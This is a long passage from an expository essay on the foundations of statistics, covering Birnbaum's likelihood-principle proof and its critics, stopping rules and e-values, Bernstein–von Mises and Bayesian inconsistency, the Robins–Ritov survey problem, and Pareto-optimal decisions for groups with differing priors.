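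The second is *conditionality*, which the statistician David Cox motivated in 1958 with an example of two measuring instruments. A coin toss decides whether a researcher uses an instrument with variance 1 or one with variance 1,000,000. Anyone who knows which one the researcher used should judge the measurement by that instrument alone. The Neyman–Pearson test described earlier, for the instrument that fails half the time, breaks this principle. In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, Gandenberger considers what would follow if instruments the researcher could have used also mattered. A researcher who won a precise thermometer in a bet ten years ago, and would otherwise be using a worse one, would have to adjust today's results to account for that bet.

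The coin example shows how the proof works. Suppose a fair coin decides between the two plans, 12 tosses or stopping at the third tail, and the result is 9 heads and 3 tails. The probability that the plan was 12 tosses is then 220/(220 + 55) = 4/5, whatever θ is. A summary that omits the plan for this result, but reports both the plan and the result for every other outcome, is therefore sufficient. By sufficiency, the result supports the same conclusion whichever plan the coin selected. By conditionality, the conclusion after each plan is the same as if that plan had been chosen without a coin toss. So 9 heads and 3 tails must support the same conclusion under both plans. The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods, and the coin toss that selects the plan can be imaginary.

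### Objections to the proof

In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, Michael Evans (2013) objects to linking the equivalences into a chain. The first and last items in a chain need not be directly related, just as two students who each shared a professor with a third may never have shared one with each other. In his example, the data are a pair of numbers, and the distribution of each number on its own does not depend on θ. A frequentist could therefore treat either number as the outcome of a coin toss and condition on it. Conditioning on the first number makes the best estimate of θ correct with probability 1/2 or 3/4, depending on θ, while conditioning on the second makes it correct with probability 1/3 or 5/6. Chaining makes the two analyses equivalent, which few frequentists would accept.

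Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, reply that Birnbaum's proof needs conditionality only for an explicit coin toss between experiments, while Evans's example requires a broader version. They also see nothing odd in chaining equivalences. If the conclusion is a function of the experiment and its result, and A gives the same conclusion as B and B the same as C, then A gives the same conclusion as C. But they agree that the example is a problem for frequentists who condition more broadly, since they know of no rule for deciding which number to condition on.

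The mathematics of this dispute is now settled for finite models. *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) verifies it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The paper shows that the broader conditionality principle implies the likelihood principle without the sufficiency principle, because four steps of conditioning connect any two results with proportional likelihoods. It is still an open question whether conditioning leaves the evidence unchanged, as Birnbaum assumed, or improves the assessment of it. If it improves the assessment, the steps go in only one direction and cannot be chained in this way. Birnbaum came to regret his two-way version of the principle, which he said had led him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom."

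The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2013) makes a different objection in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*. In the imaginary experiment, where a coin selects the plan, the P value after 9 heads and 3 tails is 0.053, the average of the two plans' P values. She reads sufficiency as requiring 0.053 and conditionality as requiring 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan. Nobody can meet both requirements for the same result, so she concludes that the proof either contradicts itself or assumes what it sets out to prove.

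Mayo's critics answer that Birnbaum's premises state when two results are equivalent as evidence, not which sampling distribution to use. Gandenberger makes this point in *U-PHIL* (Gandenberger and Hennig, 2013), a pair of posts on Mayo's blog. Peña and Berger add that under Birnbaum's wording, someone who reports 0.073 after one plan and 0.033 after the other violates sufficiency in the imaginary experiment. The critics are right about the logic. But Mayo's analysis gives a frequentist a reason to reject Birnbaum's version of sufficiency, because the summary leaves out which plan was followed, and a frequentist needs the plan to calculate error rates.

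Gandenberger defends the likelihood principle but doubts that it refutes frequentist methods. The principle concerns what the data are evidence for, while Neyman and Pearson justified their tests by long-run performance. It rules out their tests only if one also assumes that a method should never give different answers for equivalent evidence. The principle does, however, rule out reading a P value as a measure of evidence.

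### Testing until the result is significant

The strongest argument for caring about the stopping rule is that researchers can exploit it. If a researcher tests at the 5% level after each equal batch of data, the chance of at least one significant result when the null hypothesis is true is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of tests, the researcher is certain to get a significant result eventually.

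Frequentists address this by planning the looks at the data in advance and using a stricter threshold at each one. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts how McPherson brought the problem to doctors in a two-page note. With ten looks, testing at the 1.07% level each time keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Drug trials now routinely use such plans.

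Peter Armitage raised the issue with Savage at a 1959 London meeting, recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but counted this against Bayesian methods. If someone deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." He asked whether a researcher could also keep sampling until the null value lay as far out in the tail of the posterior as desired.

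Savage argued that an experimenter cannot be sure of getting strong evidence for a false hypothesis by sampling until it appears, and compared the attempt to building a perpetual-motion machine. In his example, an urn contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red, and someone draws with replacement until the likelihood ratio in favour of the mostly red urn exceeds 10. The ratio is 3 raised to the number of red draws minus the number of black draws, so red draws must outnumber black draws by three. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of this ever happening is 1/27.

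The chance that the sampling ever ends is at most 1/10, whatever the hypotheses. Each sequence of draws that would end it is at least ten times as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 under the false hypothesis, so they add up to at most 1/10 under the true one.

For an unknown mean, Savage's bound is an average over the prior. He conceded that if the mean is very slightly negative, a determined researcher is almost sure to convince a Bayesian that it is positive. His defence was that the Bayesian had been confident at the start that the mean was not so close to zero.

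Savage's argument fails for an improper uniform prior, because averaging over that prior gives the data an infinite total probability instead of 1. For normal data, the posterior probability that the mean is negative under this prior equals the one-sided P value, so a researcher can make it as small as desired by continuing to sample, even when the true mean is zero. Armitage's objection therefore holds for a prior that many Bayesians use by default.

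A Bayesian who thinks the mean could be exactly zero can protect against this by giving that value positive prior probability. In an example from Mayo, a researcher samples until the mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero and stops at 169 observations. With even prior odds and the unit normal prior used earlier for Lindley's paradox, the posterior probability of the null is 0.66, so the "significant" result slightly favours the null.

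Cox told the meeting that such a prior partly prejudges the issue, since it gives very little probability to small departures from zero. Savage replied that a poor choice of prior is no reason to adopt a method that no prior can justify. George Barnard, who first proposed that the stopping rule is irrelevant, now limited the claim to choices between specified hypotheses. If someone sets out to prove extrasensory perception by testing until the result is significant at one in ten thousand, he said, one should look at how long it took. Savage recalled that when Barnard told him in 1952 that the stopping rule is irrelevant, he thought the idea "so patently wrong," but he now found it "so patently right."

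### E-values

Frequentists have since developed tests that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. These use an *e-value*, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null in a game that is fair if the null is true. A bettor who turns $1 into $20 has evidence against the null.

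Because E is never negative, its average is at least 1/α times the probability that it reaches 1/α. The average under the null is at most 1, so

P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

Rejecting the null when E is 20 or more is therefore a test with an error rate of at most 5%.

When data arrive over time, the bettor reinvests the winnings after each observation. If each bet is fair given everything observed so far, no stopping rule can raise the bettor's average wealth above the initial $1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that this is because the wealth cannot fall below zero. (With unlimited credit, the bettor could finish ahead by doubling the stake after each loss until a win.) Now suppose the bettor stops when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or after N observations if it has not. The average wealth is then still at most $1, so the probability of having reached 1/α is at most α. Since N can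 be as large as one likes, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is also at most α, a result called *Ville's inequality*.

A researcher can therefore look at the data after every observation and reject the null if the wealth reaches 20. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) even allows the rule "stop when your boss tells you to." The researcher can also multiply e-values from successive trials, even if the result of one trial determined whether the next took place. By Savage's account, Barnard had argued that the experimenter's intention is locked inside the experimenter's head and cannot matter to anyone judging the data. These tests control the error rate without anyone needing to know that intention.

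### Bayes factors as e-values

A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under the alternative, averaged over a prior for θ, divided by their probability under the null. If the null specifies a single distribution p₀ and the prior is proper, the Bayes factor is an e-value. Its average under the null is

Σₓ p₀(x) × m₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σₓ m₁(x) = 1,

where m₁ is the averaged probability under the alternative and p₀(x) is positive for all possible data. Each new observation multiplies the Bayes factor by a ratio that also averages 1 under the null, so Ville's inequality applies. Savage's limit of a tenth is the case α = 0.1.

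For the coin, let the null be θ = ½ and the alternative a uniform prior from ½ to 1. After 9 heads and 3 tails the Bayes factor is 2.7 under either plan, far below the 20 needed to reject at 5%. The test with a plan to stop at the third tail did reject, so the freedom to stop at any time makes rejection harder. With 100 normal observations and the unit normal prior, the Bayes factor reaches 20 only when the mean is 3.3 standard errors from zero. Ten planned looks, each tested at 1.07%, require 2.6 standard errors, and a single planned test requires 1.96. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a researcher who commits to a maximum sample size can use a lower threshold, which makes up part of the difference. The researcher can still stop earlier, but continuing past the maximum may raise the false rejection rate above 5%.

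A version of Wald's theorem holds here. Polson and Zantedeschi report that when the null is a single distribution, a betting strategy is admissible exactly when every bet is fair rather than unfavourable. Multiplying the wealth from such a strategy by the null probability of the data gives a probability distribution over data sequences. The wealth is therefore a likelihood ratio of some alternative to the null, though this alternative need not be an average over the parameters of anyone's model.

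A Bayes factor may not be an e-value when the null is *composite*, meaning that it includes several distributions. An e-value must average at most 1 under each of them, but a Bayes factor is only guaranteed to average 1 under their prior-weighted mixture. Suppose the null is that a coin's chance of heads is 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior weight, and the alternative is 0.9. After one toss, the Bayes factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for heads and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for tails. Its average is 0.52 if the true chance is 0.2 and 1.48 if it is 0.8. In the second case, a bettor would expect to profit even though the null is true.

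Dividing by the largest probability that any null distribution gives the data solves this problem. The values become 0.9/0.8 for heads and 0.1/0.8 for tails, which average 0.925 and 0.325 in the two cases. This works for any composite null but makes the null harder to reject. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that some Bayes factors for composite nulls remain valid under any stopping rule, but only if the prior and the hypotheses meet certain conditions.

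### Choosing the loss after seeing the data

Researchers also adjust the significance level after seeing the result. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an epidemiologist who rejects at the 1% level if the P value is 0.01 and at the 5% level if it is 0.05. If she would do this for any P value up to 0.10, her real error rate is 10%. The practice is understandable because the stakes may depend on the data. For example, an investor may put more money into a drug if the first trial looks better.

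Chugg and colleagues replace the error rate with an expected loss. Let L be the loss from a false rejection, scaled so that an expected loss of 1 is acceptable. A fixed 5% test corresponds to L = 20. Suppose the data, or even an opponent who has seen them, can determine L. The epidemiologist's practice amounts to setting L = 1/p for a P value of p. Under the null, P values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average loss is the integral of 1/p from 0 to 0.10, which is infinite.

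If the researcher instead rejects only when E is at least L, the loss under the null is either 0 or L and never exceeds E. The average loss under the null is therefore at most 1, however L was chosen. For a single null distribution and a single alternative, Chugg and colleagues prove that every admissible test of this kind is based on an e-value. When L is fixed in advance, their theory reduces to Neyman and Pearson's.

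Bayesians have no difficulty with losses chosen after seeing the data, since they minimize expected loss under the posterior, whatever the loss. But as Chugg and colleagues note, they give up a guarantee about false rejections that does not depend on a prior. The Bayesian and e-value rules can still coincide. If L is the loss from a false rejection, a Bayesian who has even prior odds and assigns a loss of 1 to missing a real effect rejects the null when the Bayes factor exceeds L. For a null with a single distribution, the Bayes factor is an e-value, so this Bayesian's expected loss under the null is at most 1. If the prior odds favour an effect by 3 to 1, the Bayesian rejects once the Bayes factor exceeds L/3, and the bound on the expected loss rises to 3.

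## Large samples and models with very many parameters

With 12 tosses of a coin, the prior or the stopping plan can determine the conclusion. With many more tosses, Bayesian and frequentist intervals become nearly the same for almost any prior. This agreement is the strongest practical reconciliation of the two schools, but it requires few unknown quantities relative to the amount of data.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

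The *maximum-likelihood estimate* θ̂ is the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. For a coin it is the share of heads. The *Fisher information* I(θ) measures how sharply one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values, and for a coin it is 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior after n independent observations is approximately

normal, with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(n I(θ̂)),

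and the error of the approximation goes to zero as n grows.

The logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the prior plus n terms from the data. Near θ̂, those terms add up to roughly a constant minus n I(θ̂)(θ − θ̂)²/2, which is the logarithm of a normal density with variance 1/(n I(θ̂)). The posterior is concentrated in a range whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A continuous prior is almost constant over such a short range, so it barely affects the posterior. Frequentist theory shows separately that over repeated samples θ̂ is approximately normally distributed around the true θ with the same variance. The interval θ̂ ± 1.96/√(n I(θ̂)) therefore contains about 95% of the posterior probability and also has coverage of about 95%.

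The table gives 95% intervals for θ when 30% of the tosses land heads. The last row uses a fairly strong prior, which adds 20 imaginary heads and 20 imaginary tails:

| Method | 100 tosses | 10,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.210 to 0.390 | 0.2910 to 0.3090 |
| Uniform prior | 0.219 to 0.396 | 0.2911 to 0.3091 |
| 20 imaginary heads and 20 tails | 0.280 to 0.438 | 0.2919 to 0.3098 |

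How much data is enough depends on the prior. The Bayesian whose prior was equivalent to 500 heads and 500 tails has a posterior mean that is still about four standard errors too high after 100,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. After 10 million tosses, it is less than half a standard error too high.

Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, state the theorem for smooth models with few parameters and priors with continuous, positive densities. A coin can break most of the conditions:

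- Under a uniform prior from 0 to 0.1, a coin with θ = 0.3 gives a posterior that piles up just below 0.1, however many tosses there are. A prior that puts a lump of probability on one exact value is not a continuous density either, which is why Lindley's paradox gets worse as the sample grows.
- If the coin never lands heads, the true value is at the edge of the range. Under a uniform prior the posterior then peaks at 0 and falls away like an exponential curve, so it never becomes normal.
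- If someone mistakenly records every toss twice, the model is wrong. The posterior is too narrow by a factor of √2, and a 95% credible interval has coverage of about 83%. A confidence interval that relies on the same wrong model does no better.

### Matching priors

Under most smooth priors, the coverage of a one-sided 95% credible limit differs from 95% by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Under a *matching prior*, the difference shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. Welch and Peers showed in 1963 that the Jeffreys prior is a matching prior for a single continuous parameter.

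The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to √I(θ). A single parameter always has a scale on which the information is the same everywhere. For a coin, this scale is the angle whose sine is √θ. The Jeffreys prior is flat on that scale, and the problem resembles estimating a normal mean, for which a flat prior gives exact coverage. For a coin, as in the earlier example of 50 tosses, posterior probability matches coverage only on average over nearby values of θ.

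Bayarri and Berger recommend such priors to frequentists as an easy way to get confidence intervals. In one of their examples, a doctor wants to know how likely a patient with a positive test is to have the disease. This depends on how common the disease is and how often the test is positive in sick and in healthy people, and each of these three rates is estimated from 20 observations. Ideally, a 95% interval misses the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. When the rates are 10%, 90% and 10%, the interval from Jeffreys priors misses 2.2% of the time on one side and 2.5% on the other. A standard frequentist method based on log-odds misses 0.2% and 0.03% of the time, so its intervals are much wider than they need to be.

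The Jeffreys prior can fail when there are many parameters. Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the classic case in 1948. Someone measures each of n objects twice, with the same unknown error variance σ², so every new object adds an unknown mean. The two measurements of an object differ by an amount with variance 2σ², so half the average squared difference converges to σ² as n grows. But the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior converges to σ²/2. The maximum likelihood estimate has essentially the same error. The *reference prior*, another default, is designed to let the data contribute as much information as possible, and it corrects the error. Bayarri and Berger concede that such a fault can be difficult or impossible to discover from within the Bayesian approach.

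### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

A more modest hope is that the posterior is consistent, meaning that it concentrates around the truth as the sample grows. Joseph Doob proved a theorem of this kind in 1949, and Ritov gives a short proof of a related result. Suppose θ is drawn from the prior, data are drawn given θ, and a second value θ′ is drawn from the posterior. Given the data, θ and θ′ have the same distribution. If some estimator is almost certain to be close to θ, it is equally certain to be close to θ′, so θ and θ′ are almost certainly close to each other. The posterior therefore concentrates around the truth.

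This reasoning averages over the prior, so the posterior can still be inconsistent on a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. That exception is small when the number of parameters is fixed and the prior density is positive, and Bayarri and Berger report that posteriors are then virtually always consistent. With very many parameters, the exceptions can include values that nobody would want to rule out.

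Ritov and colleagues illustrate this with a prior under which k unknown quantities are independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown spread. They divide the average fourth power of the quantities' deviations from their mean by the square of the average squared deviation. The prior probability that this ratio is below 2.5 is 0.82 for 5 quantities, 0.27 for 50 and 0.0025 for 500. Numbers spread evenly between two limits have a ratio of 1.8, so with 500 quantities this vague-looking prior practically excludes them.

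In 1963 David Freedman constructed the first striking examples of a posterior that converges to the wrong distribution. In one, the data are whole numbers with an unknown distribution, which has infinitely many parameters, one for the probability of each number. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. As data accumulate, the posterior nevertheless concentrates on a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. This can happen because a distribution can be close to the truth in Freedman's sense and still make large numbers far too rare, and large numbers keep appearing in the data.

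That prior was designed to fail, but Persi Diaconis and Freedman found a more natural case in 1986. They estimated the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, using a standard prior for the shape built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For some true shapes, the posterior for the centre swings between two wrong values as data accumulate. The posterior behaves roughly as if the errors followed the Cauchy distribution. If errors cluster around −2 and 2 in equal numbers, the Cauchy likelihood peaks about 1.73 to either side of the true centre.

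### Missing answers with known probabilities

These failures depend on particular priors, but in 1997 Robins and Ritov found a problem in which every prior that ignores a certain piece of information runs into difficulty.

Suppose a university wants to know what share θ of its students are firstborn. It surveys a random selection, in which each student's chance w of being selected is known and depends on many facts in the university's records. In a simple case with 10,000 students, half have w = 0.9 and half have w = 0.1. In the first half 60% are firstborn and in the second 40%, so θ is 50%. About 5,000 students answer, and about 2,900 of them (58%) are firstborn.

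The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* corrects for this by counting each firstborn student who answers 1/w times and dividing the total by n, the number of students. In the example, 2,700 students count 1/0.9 times and 200 count 10 times, which makes 5,000 out of 10,000, or 50%. It is unbiased in general. Let q be the chance that a student with given records is firstborn, and suppose that being selected has no further connection with being firstborn. The expected contribution of such a student is then

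w × q × (1/w) = q,

and the average of q over all students is θ. Nothing needs to be known about how q depends on the records. If no w is below some positive number c, the standard error is at most 1/√(cn).

The likelihood has two factors. One contains q or 1 − q for each student who answered, and the other contains the selection probability w or 1 − w for every student. The second factor does not involve q, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem, and the posterior for q does not depend on w unless the prior for q does. When records are so detailed that no two students are alike, a Bayesian who considers the students similar and sees no connection between w and birth order will estimate θ at about 58%, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.7 points.

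Ritov and colleagues prove that no such prior can work in general. Suppose half the students have w = 3/4 and half have w = 1/4, in no recognizable pattern. In one world, every student has a 5/8 chance of being firstborn, so θ is 5/8. In the other, each student's chance equals their w, so θ is 1/2. In both worlds, half the students answer, and 5/8 of those who answer are firstborn. Someone who ignores w cannot tell the two worlds apart with any amount of data, so their estimate must be wrong in at least one of them. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which uses w, converges to θ in both.

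Robins and Ritov concluded that methods obeying the likelihood principle, including maximum likelihood and Bayes with independent priors for q and w, cannot be *uniformly consistent* here, meaning that no sample size guarantees a small error whatever the truth is. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) also reports that Robins and Larry Wasserman concluded in 2000 that any procedure with good frequentist properties in this problem must violate the likelihood principle.

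The frequentist estimator has weaknesses too. *Comment* (2008), a contribution to a debate about weighted estimators, points out that its estimate of a proportion can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If one firstborn student with w = 0.05 answers in a sample of ten, that student alone brings the estimate to 200%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n avoids this but introduces a small bias. When q is a smooth function with few parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies, and Ritov and colleagues agree that the Bayesian estimate beats Horvitz–Thompson.

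### Priors that use the probabilities

The main Bayesian reply is that assuming q and w are independent expresses a strong opinion. In *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, Linero (2021) considers the *selection bias*, the difference between the average among those who answer and the average among everyone. It equals the covariance of q and w divided by the average w. In the survey this is 0.04/0.5, or 8 points.

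Suppose the 10,000 students have independent values of q with a standard deviation of 0.3, and w has a standard deviation of 0.4. The products of the deviations of q and w mostly cancel, so the covariance has a standard deviation of 0.3 × 0.4/√10,000 = 0.0012, and the selection bias has a standard deviation of 0.24 points. A bias of 8 points is then 33 standard deviations from zero. Linero calls such a prior dogmatic, and proves that in a regression with P covariates the prior variance of the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/P. He finds this unreasonable on Bayesian grounds, since measuring more covariates should not make anyone more confident that selection is harmless. The problem is milder when the covariates are strongly correlated, because they then act like fewer covariates.

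His remedy is to let the outcome depend directly on the selection mechanism, with a flat prior on the strength of the connection. He tested it in simulations estimating the effect of an exposure in 200 people with 1,000 covariates. With moderate selection bias, 95% credible intervals had coverage of 95% under the new prior and 12% under the independent prior. With stronger bias, coverage was 96% and 0%. With no bias, it was 95% and 90%, but the new prior had a larger typical error (0.11 against 0.08).

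Other Bayesians aim for frequentist guarantees directly. A method is *doubly robust* if it is consistent when either the outcome model or the selection model is right. Linero thinks priors with this property are often easy to build. When w is known, adding 1/w to the outcome model as a covariate makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/√n. More recently, Christoph Breunig, Ruixuan Liu and Zhengfei Yu adjusted both the prior and the posterior, and proved a Bernstein–von Mises theorem in which a smoother selection model can make up for a rougher outcome model.

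Ritov does not dispute that such methods work. In the survey, a prior that treats the rates of firstborns among students with w = 0.9 and students with w = 0.1 as unrelated leads to the Horvitz–Thompson answer of 50%. He objects that this prior doesn't describe the opinion of someone who sees no reason for a connection between the two rates. Such a person might honestly allow for a weak connection, but not for an unrestricted one.

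Linero's argument seems stronger when there are two groups, since hardly anyone would be confident at 33 standard deviations that selection is harmless. Ritov's objection is stronger when w takes thousands of different values, because a Bayesian then has to describe how q might vary with w, which the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does not require. A description that works for one estimate can also fail for another. Ritov and colleagues construct a prior that links q to 1/w and reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the overall average, but gives inconsistent estimates of the average among people with a high w.

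### One prior for every question

Ritov's 2025 paper generalizes this complaint. It rejects three mathematical arguments for Bayesian statistics: that posteriors are consistent, that admissible rules are Bayesian, and that rational choice in Savage's sense requires a prior. Ritov replies to the first that consistency is guaranteed only for parameter values the prior makes likely, and that in high dimensions two nearly identical priors can make completely different values likely. For example, if a prior treats 25 million quantities as independent normal draws with variance 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.0002. The difference between a mean of 0 and a mean of 0.002 is then detectable, but nobody's opinions are precise enough to choose between the two.

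Wald's proof takes its prior from the chosen rule, not from anyone's beliefs. Ritov makes a similar point about Savage's axioms, which he says imply that a person weights the possible states but not that those weights are beliefs. He adds that if someone applies the axioms only after seeing the data, nothing connects their choice to what they would have done with other data. This last point does not affect a person who ranks complete plans in advance, as Savage intended.

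One of his examples concerns the effect of a dose on an outcome in patients from many hospitals. Each hospital adds one unknown amount to its patients' doses and another to their outcomes. If two patients come from the same hospital, taking the differences between their doses and between their outcomes removes both amounts, so a cautious frequentist uses only these pairs. Some hospitals have just one patient in the data. A Bayesian who sees no connection between a hospital's size and its quality will treat these hospitals as a random subset and use their patients too.

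Suppose the hospital effects raise the apparent effect of the dose by 0.25 in hospitals with two patients and by 0.15 in hospitals with one. The Bayesian learns the 0.25 from the two-patient hospitals and subtracts it in both kinds, so the one-patient hospitals give an estimate that is 0.10 too low, however many there are. A prior that lets the two kinds of hospital differ without restriction removes this bias by making the one-patient hospitals irrelevant to the estimate. Ritov notes that most pragmatic Bayesians are happy with this prior, though it does not reflect what they believe about hospitals.

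Another example, the *white-noise model*, has many unknown quantities, each measured once with noise. In a simplified version, there are 10,000 quantities, all between −0.01 and 0.01, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. A Bayesian with independent uniform priors multiplies each measurement by about 0.003, because the prior is much more informative than the data. This estimates the individual quantities very well, with a total squared error of at most about 1, compared with about 100 for the raw measurements.

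Now suppose we want to estimate the sum of the quantities, and three quarters of them are 0.01 and the rest −0.01. The true sum is 50. The sum of the measurements is right on average and has a standard error of 10. The Bayesian's estimate is about 0.2, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.6. Under squared error, a Bayesian's estimate of a sum must be the sum of the individual estimates, and here thousands of tiny biases are in the same direction. A frequentist can use one set of estimates for the quantities and another for their sum.

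The Bayesian can repair the estimate of the sum by giving the quantities a common unknown mean with a flat prior. But if the first 5,000 quantities are all 0.01 and the others are all −0.01, the difference between the sums of the two halves is 100, and that prior gives an estimate close to zero. Ritov and colleagues prove, for an infinite version of the problem, that every prior confined to the possible values fails in this way for some weighted sum. Each weighted sum does, however, have a prior that works for it.

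The frequentist guarantee also has a limit, because it applies only to a weighted sum chosen in advance. Someone who looked at the measurements first and weighted each by its sign would get a total of about 800, when the true total cannot exceed 100. The Bayesian's estimates would avoid this error.

Stefan Harmeling and Marc Toussaint defended the Bayesian side of the Robins–Ritov problem by arguing that independently chosen quantities are very unlikely to be correlated by accident. Ritov and colleagues responded with two unrelated pictures, a simulated jet of fluid and a scan of a spine. They added noise to the first and estimated the sum of its pixels, weighted by the brightness of the second. The Bayesian estimate of the first picture was closer to the original pixel by pixel than the noisy data, but its weighted sum had a typical error of 19.01, compared with 1.04 for the noisy data.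 Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so two pictures with 110,100 pixels offer far fewer independent comparisons than that, and correlations often arise by chance.

They then used the second picture to set how many times they measured each pixel of the first. A Bayesian treats this as an irrelevant stopping rule. The typical error in the total brightness was 0.05 for the Bayesian estimate and 0.009 for the maximum-likelihood estimate. When every pixel had the same number of measurements, the errors were 0.0071 and 0.0072.

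Ritov raises a further difficulty with regressions that have more possible explanatory factors than observations. Good methods include more factors as the sample grows, so a prior that imitates them has to change with the sample size. He doubts that someone who expected a thousand observations and received a million can consistently say that the larger sample changed their prior uncertainty.

A Bayesian can still choose a good prior for a given purpose. Ritov and colleagues use a version of Wald's theorem to prove that, under certain conditions, some prior always yields a rule whose maximum risk is almost the smallest possible. Ritov again calls such methods "frequentist procedures using Bayesian technique". On this view, the 95% attached to a credible interval must be justified by the interval's coverage. The description fits Linero's prior less well, because Linero starts from an opinion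 about selection bias and evaluates the coverage afterwards.

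## Decisions shared by people with different priors

Linero and Ritov disagree about which prior an honest Bayesian should hold. When several people must make one decision, each may honestly hold a different prior, but the group needs a single rule. This happens on a hospital committee or when a company asks a regulator to approve a drug.

### One loss, several priors

Suppose the members of a group agree on the loss but not on the prior. Member i has prior πᵢ and judges a rule δ by its Bayes risk r(πᵢ, δ). A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if every rule with a lower Bayes risk for one member has a higher one for another.

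The proof of Wald's theorem works here too, with members in place of parameter values. For any Pareto-optimal rule it supplies weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and the rule minimizes

Σ wᵢ r(πᵢ, δ) = Σ wᵢ ∫ R(θ, δ) πᵢ(θ) dθ = ∫ R(θ, δ) [Σ wᵢ πᵢ(θ)] dθ.

The last expression is the Bayes risk for a single prior, the weighted mixture in the square brackets. Every Pareto-optimal rule is therefore a Bayes rule for some mixture of the members' priors. The same steps work when the members disagree about the model for the data, provided each has a joint distribution for θ and the data. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the members have to negotiate them.

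### Weights that follow the data

Applying Bayes' theorem to the mixture changes the weights. After data x, person i's weight is proportional to wᵢ mᵢ(x), where mᵢ(x) is the probability person i gave to x beforehand.

Suppose an optimist gives a treatment an 80% chance of working and a sceptic gives it 20%, and the group's probability is an average of theirs, with equal weights at first. A test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the treatment works, comes out positive. The optimist had given a positive result a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the sceptic 0.32, so their weights become 0.68 and 0.32. Their posterior probabilities that the treatment works are 0.94 and 0.50, so the group's probability is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80.

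It might seem fairer to keep the weights equal and average 0.94 and 0.50, which gives 0.72. But this leaves both of them worse off. Suppose the group has to state a probability that the treatment works, with squared error as the loss. With shifting weights it states 0.80 after a positive test and 0.20 after a negative one, and its risk is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160

whether or not the treatment works. With fixed weights it states 0.72 or 0.28, and the risk is 0.166 in both cases. The rule with fixed weights is dominated, so the optimist and the sceptic both have a reason to reject it, whoever is right about the treatment.

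### When the losses differ too

If the members also have different losses, a Pareto-optimal rule still minimizes a weighted sum of their Bayes risks. After data x, this means choosing the action with the smallest value of

Σ wᵢ mᵢ(x) × (person i's expected loss under person i's own posterior).

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived a version of this result for a series of decisions. Two players with different beliefs and different utilities build a machine to act for them both. A Pareto-optimal machine judges how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs, and over time it gives more priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Critch contrasts this with the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, in which a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The weights in that theorem stay fixed, which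 is inadequate when the members' beliefs differ.

When the members have different losses, however, the shift in weights becomes a bet between them. Suppose the optimist and the sceptic jointly own a workshop that can make only one of their two products. They could toss a coin, which gives each a 50% chance of winning. Or they could make the optimist's product if the test is positive and the sceptic's if it is negative. Each then expects to win with probability 68%, so both prefer the test. But only one of them can win, so the test cannot improve both their chances. If the treatment works, the optimist's chance is 80% and the sceptic's is 20%, so the sceptic would have done better with the coin toss.

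### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Economists have asked whether a group should respect this kind of agreement. In an example that Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler published in 2004, two gentlemen are about to fight a duel. Suppose each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure he will win. Each then expects 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, so both want to fight.

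Now suppose that someone has to decide for both of them, with one probability p that the first gentleman wins and a weight λ on his utility. The duel is worth

λ(6p − 5) + (1 − λ)(1 − 6p).

With equal weights this is −2, whatever p is. If p lies between the two men's opinions, 0.15 and 0.85, the duel has a positive value only if one of them has more than 97.6% of the weight. So a decision-maker who wants to respect their shared wish to fight must give almost all the weight to one of them.

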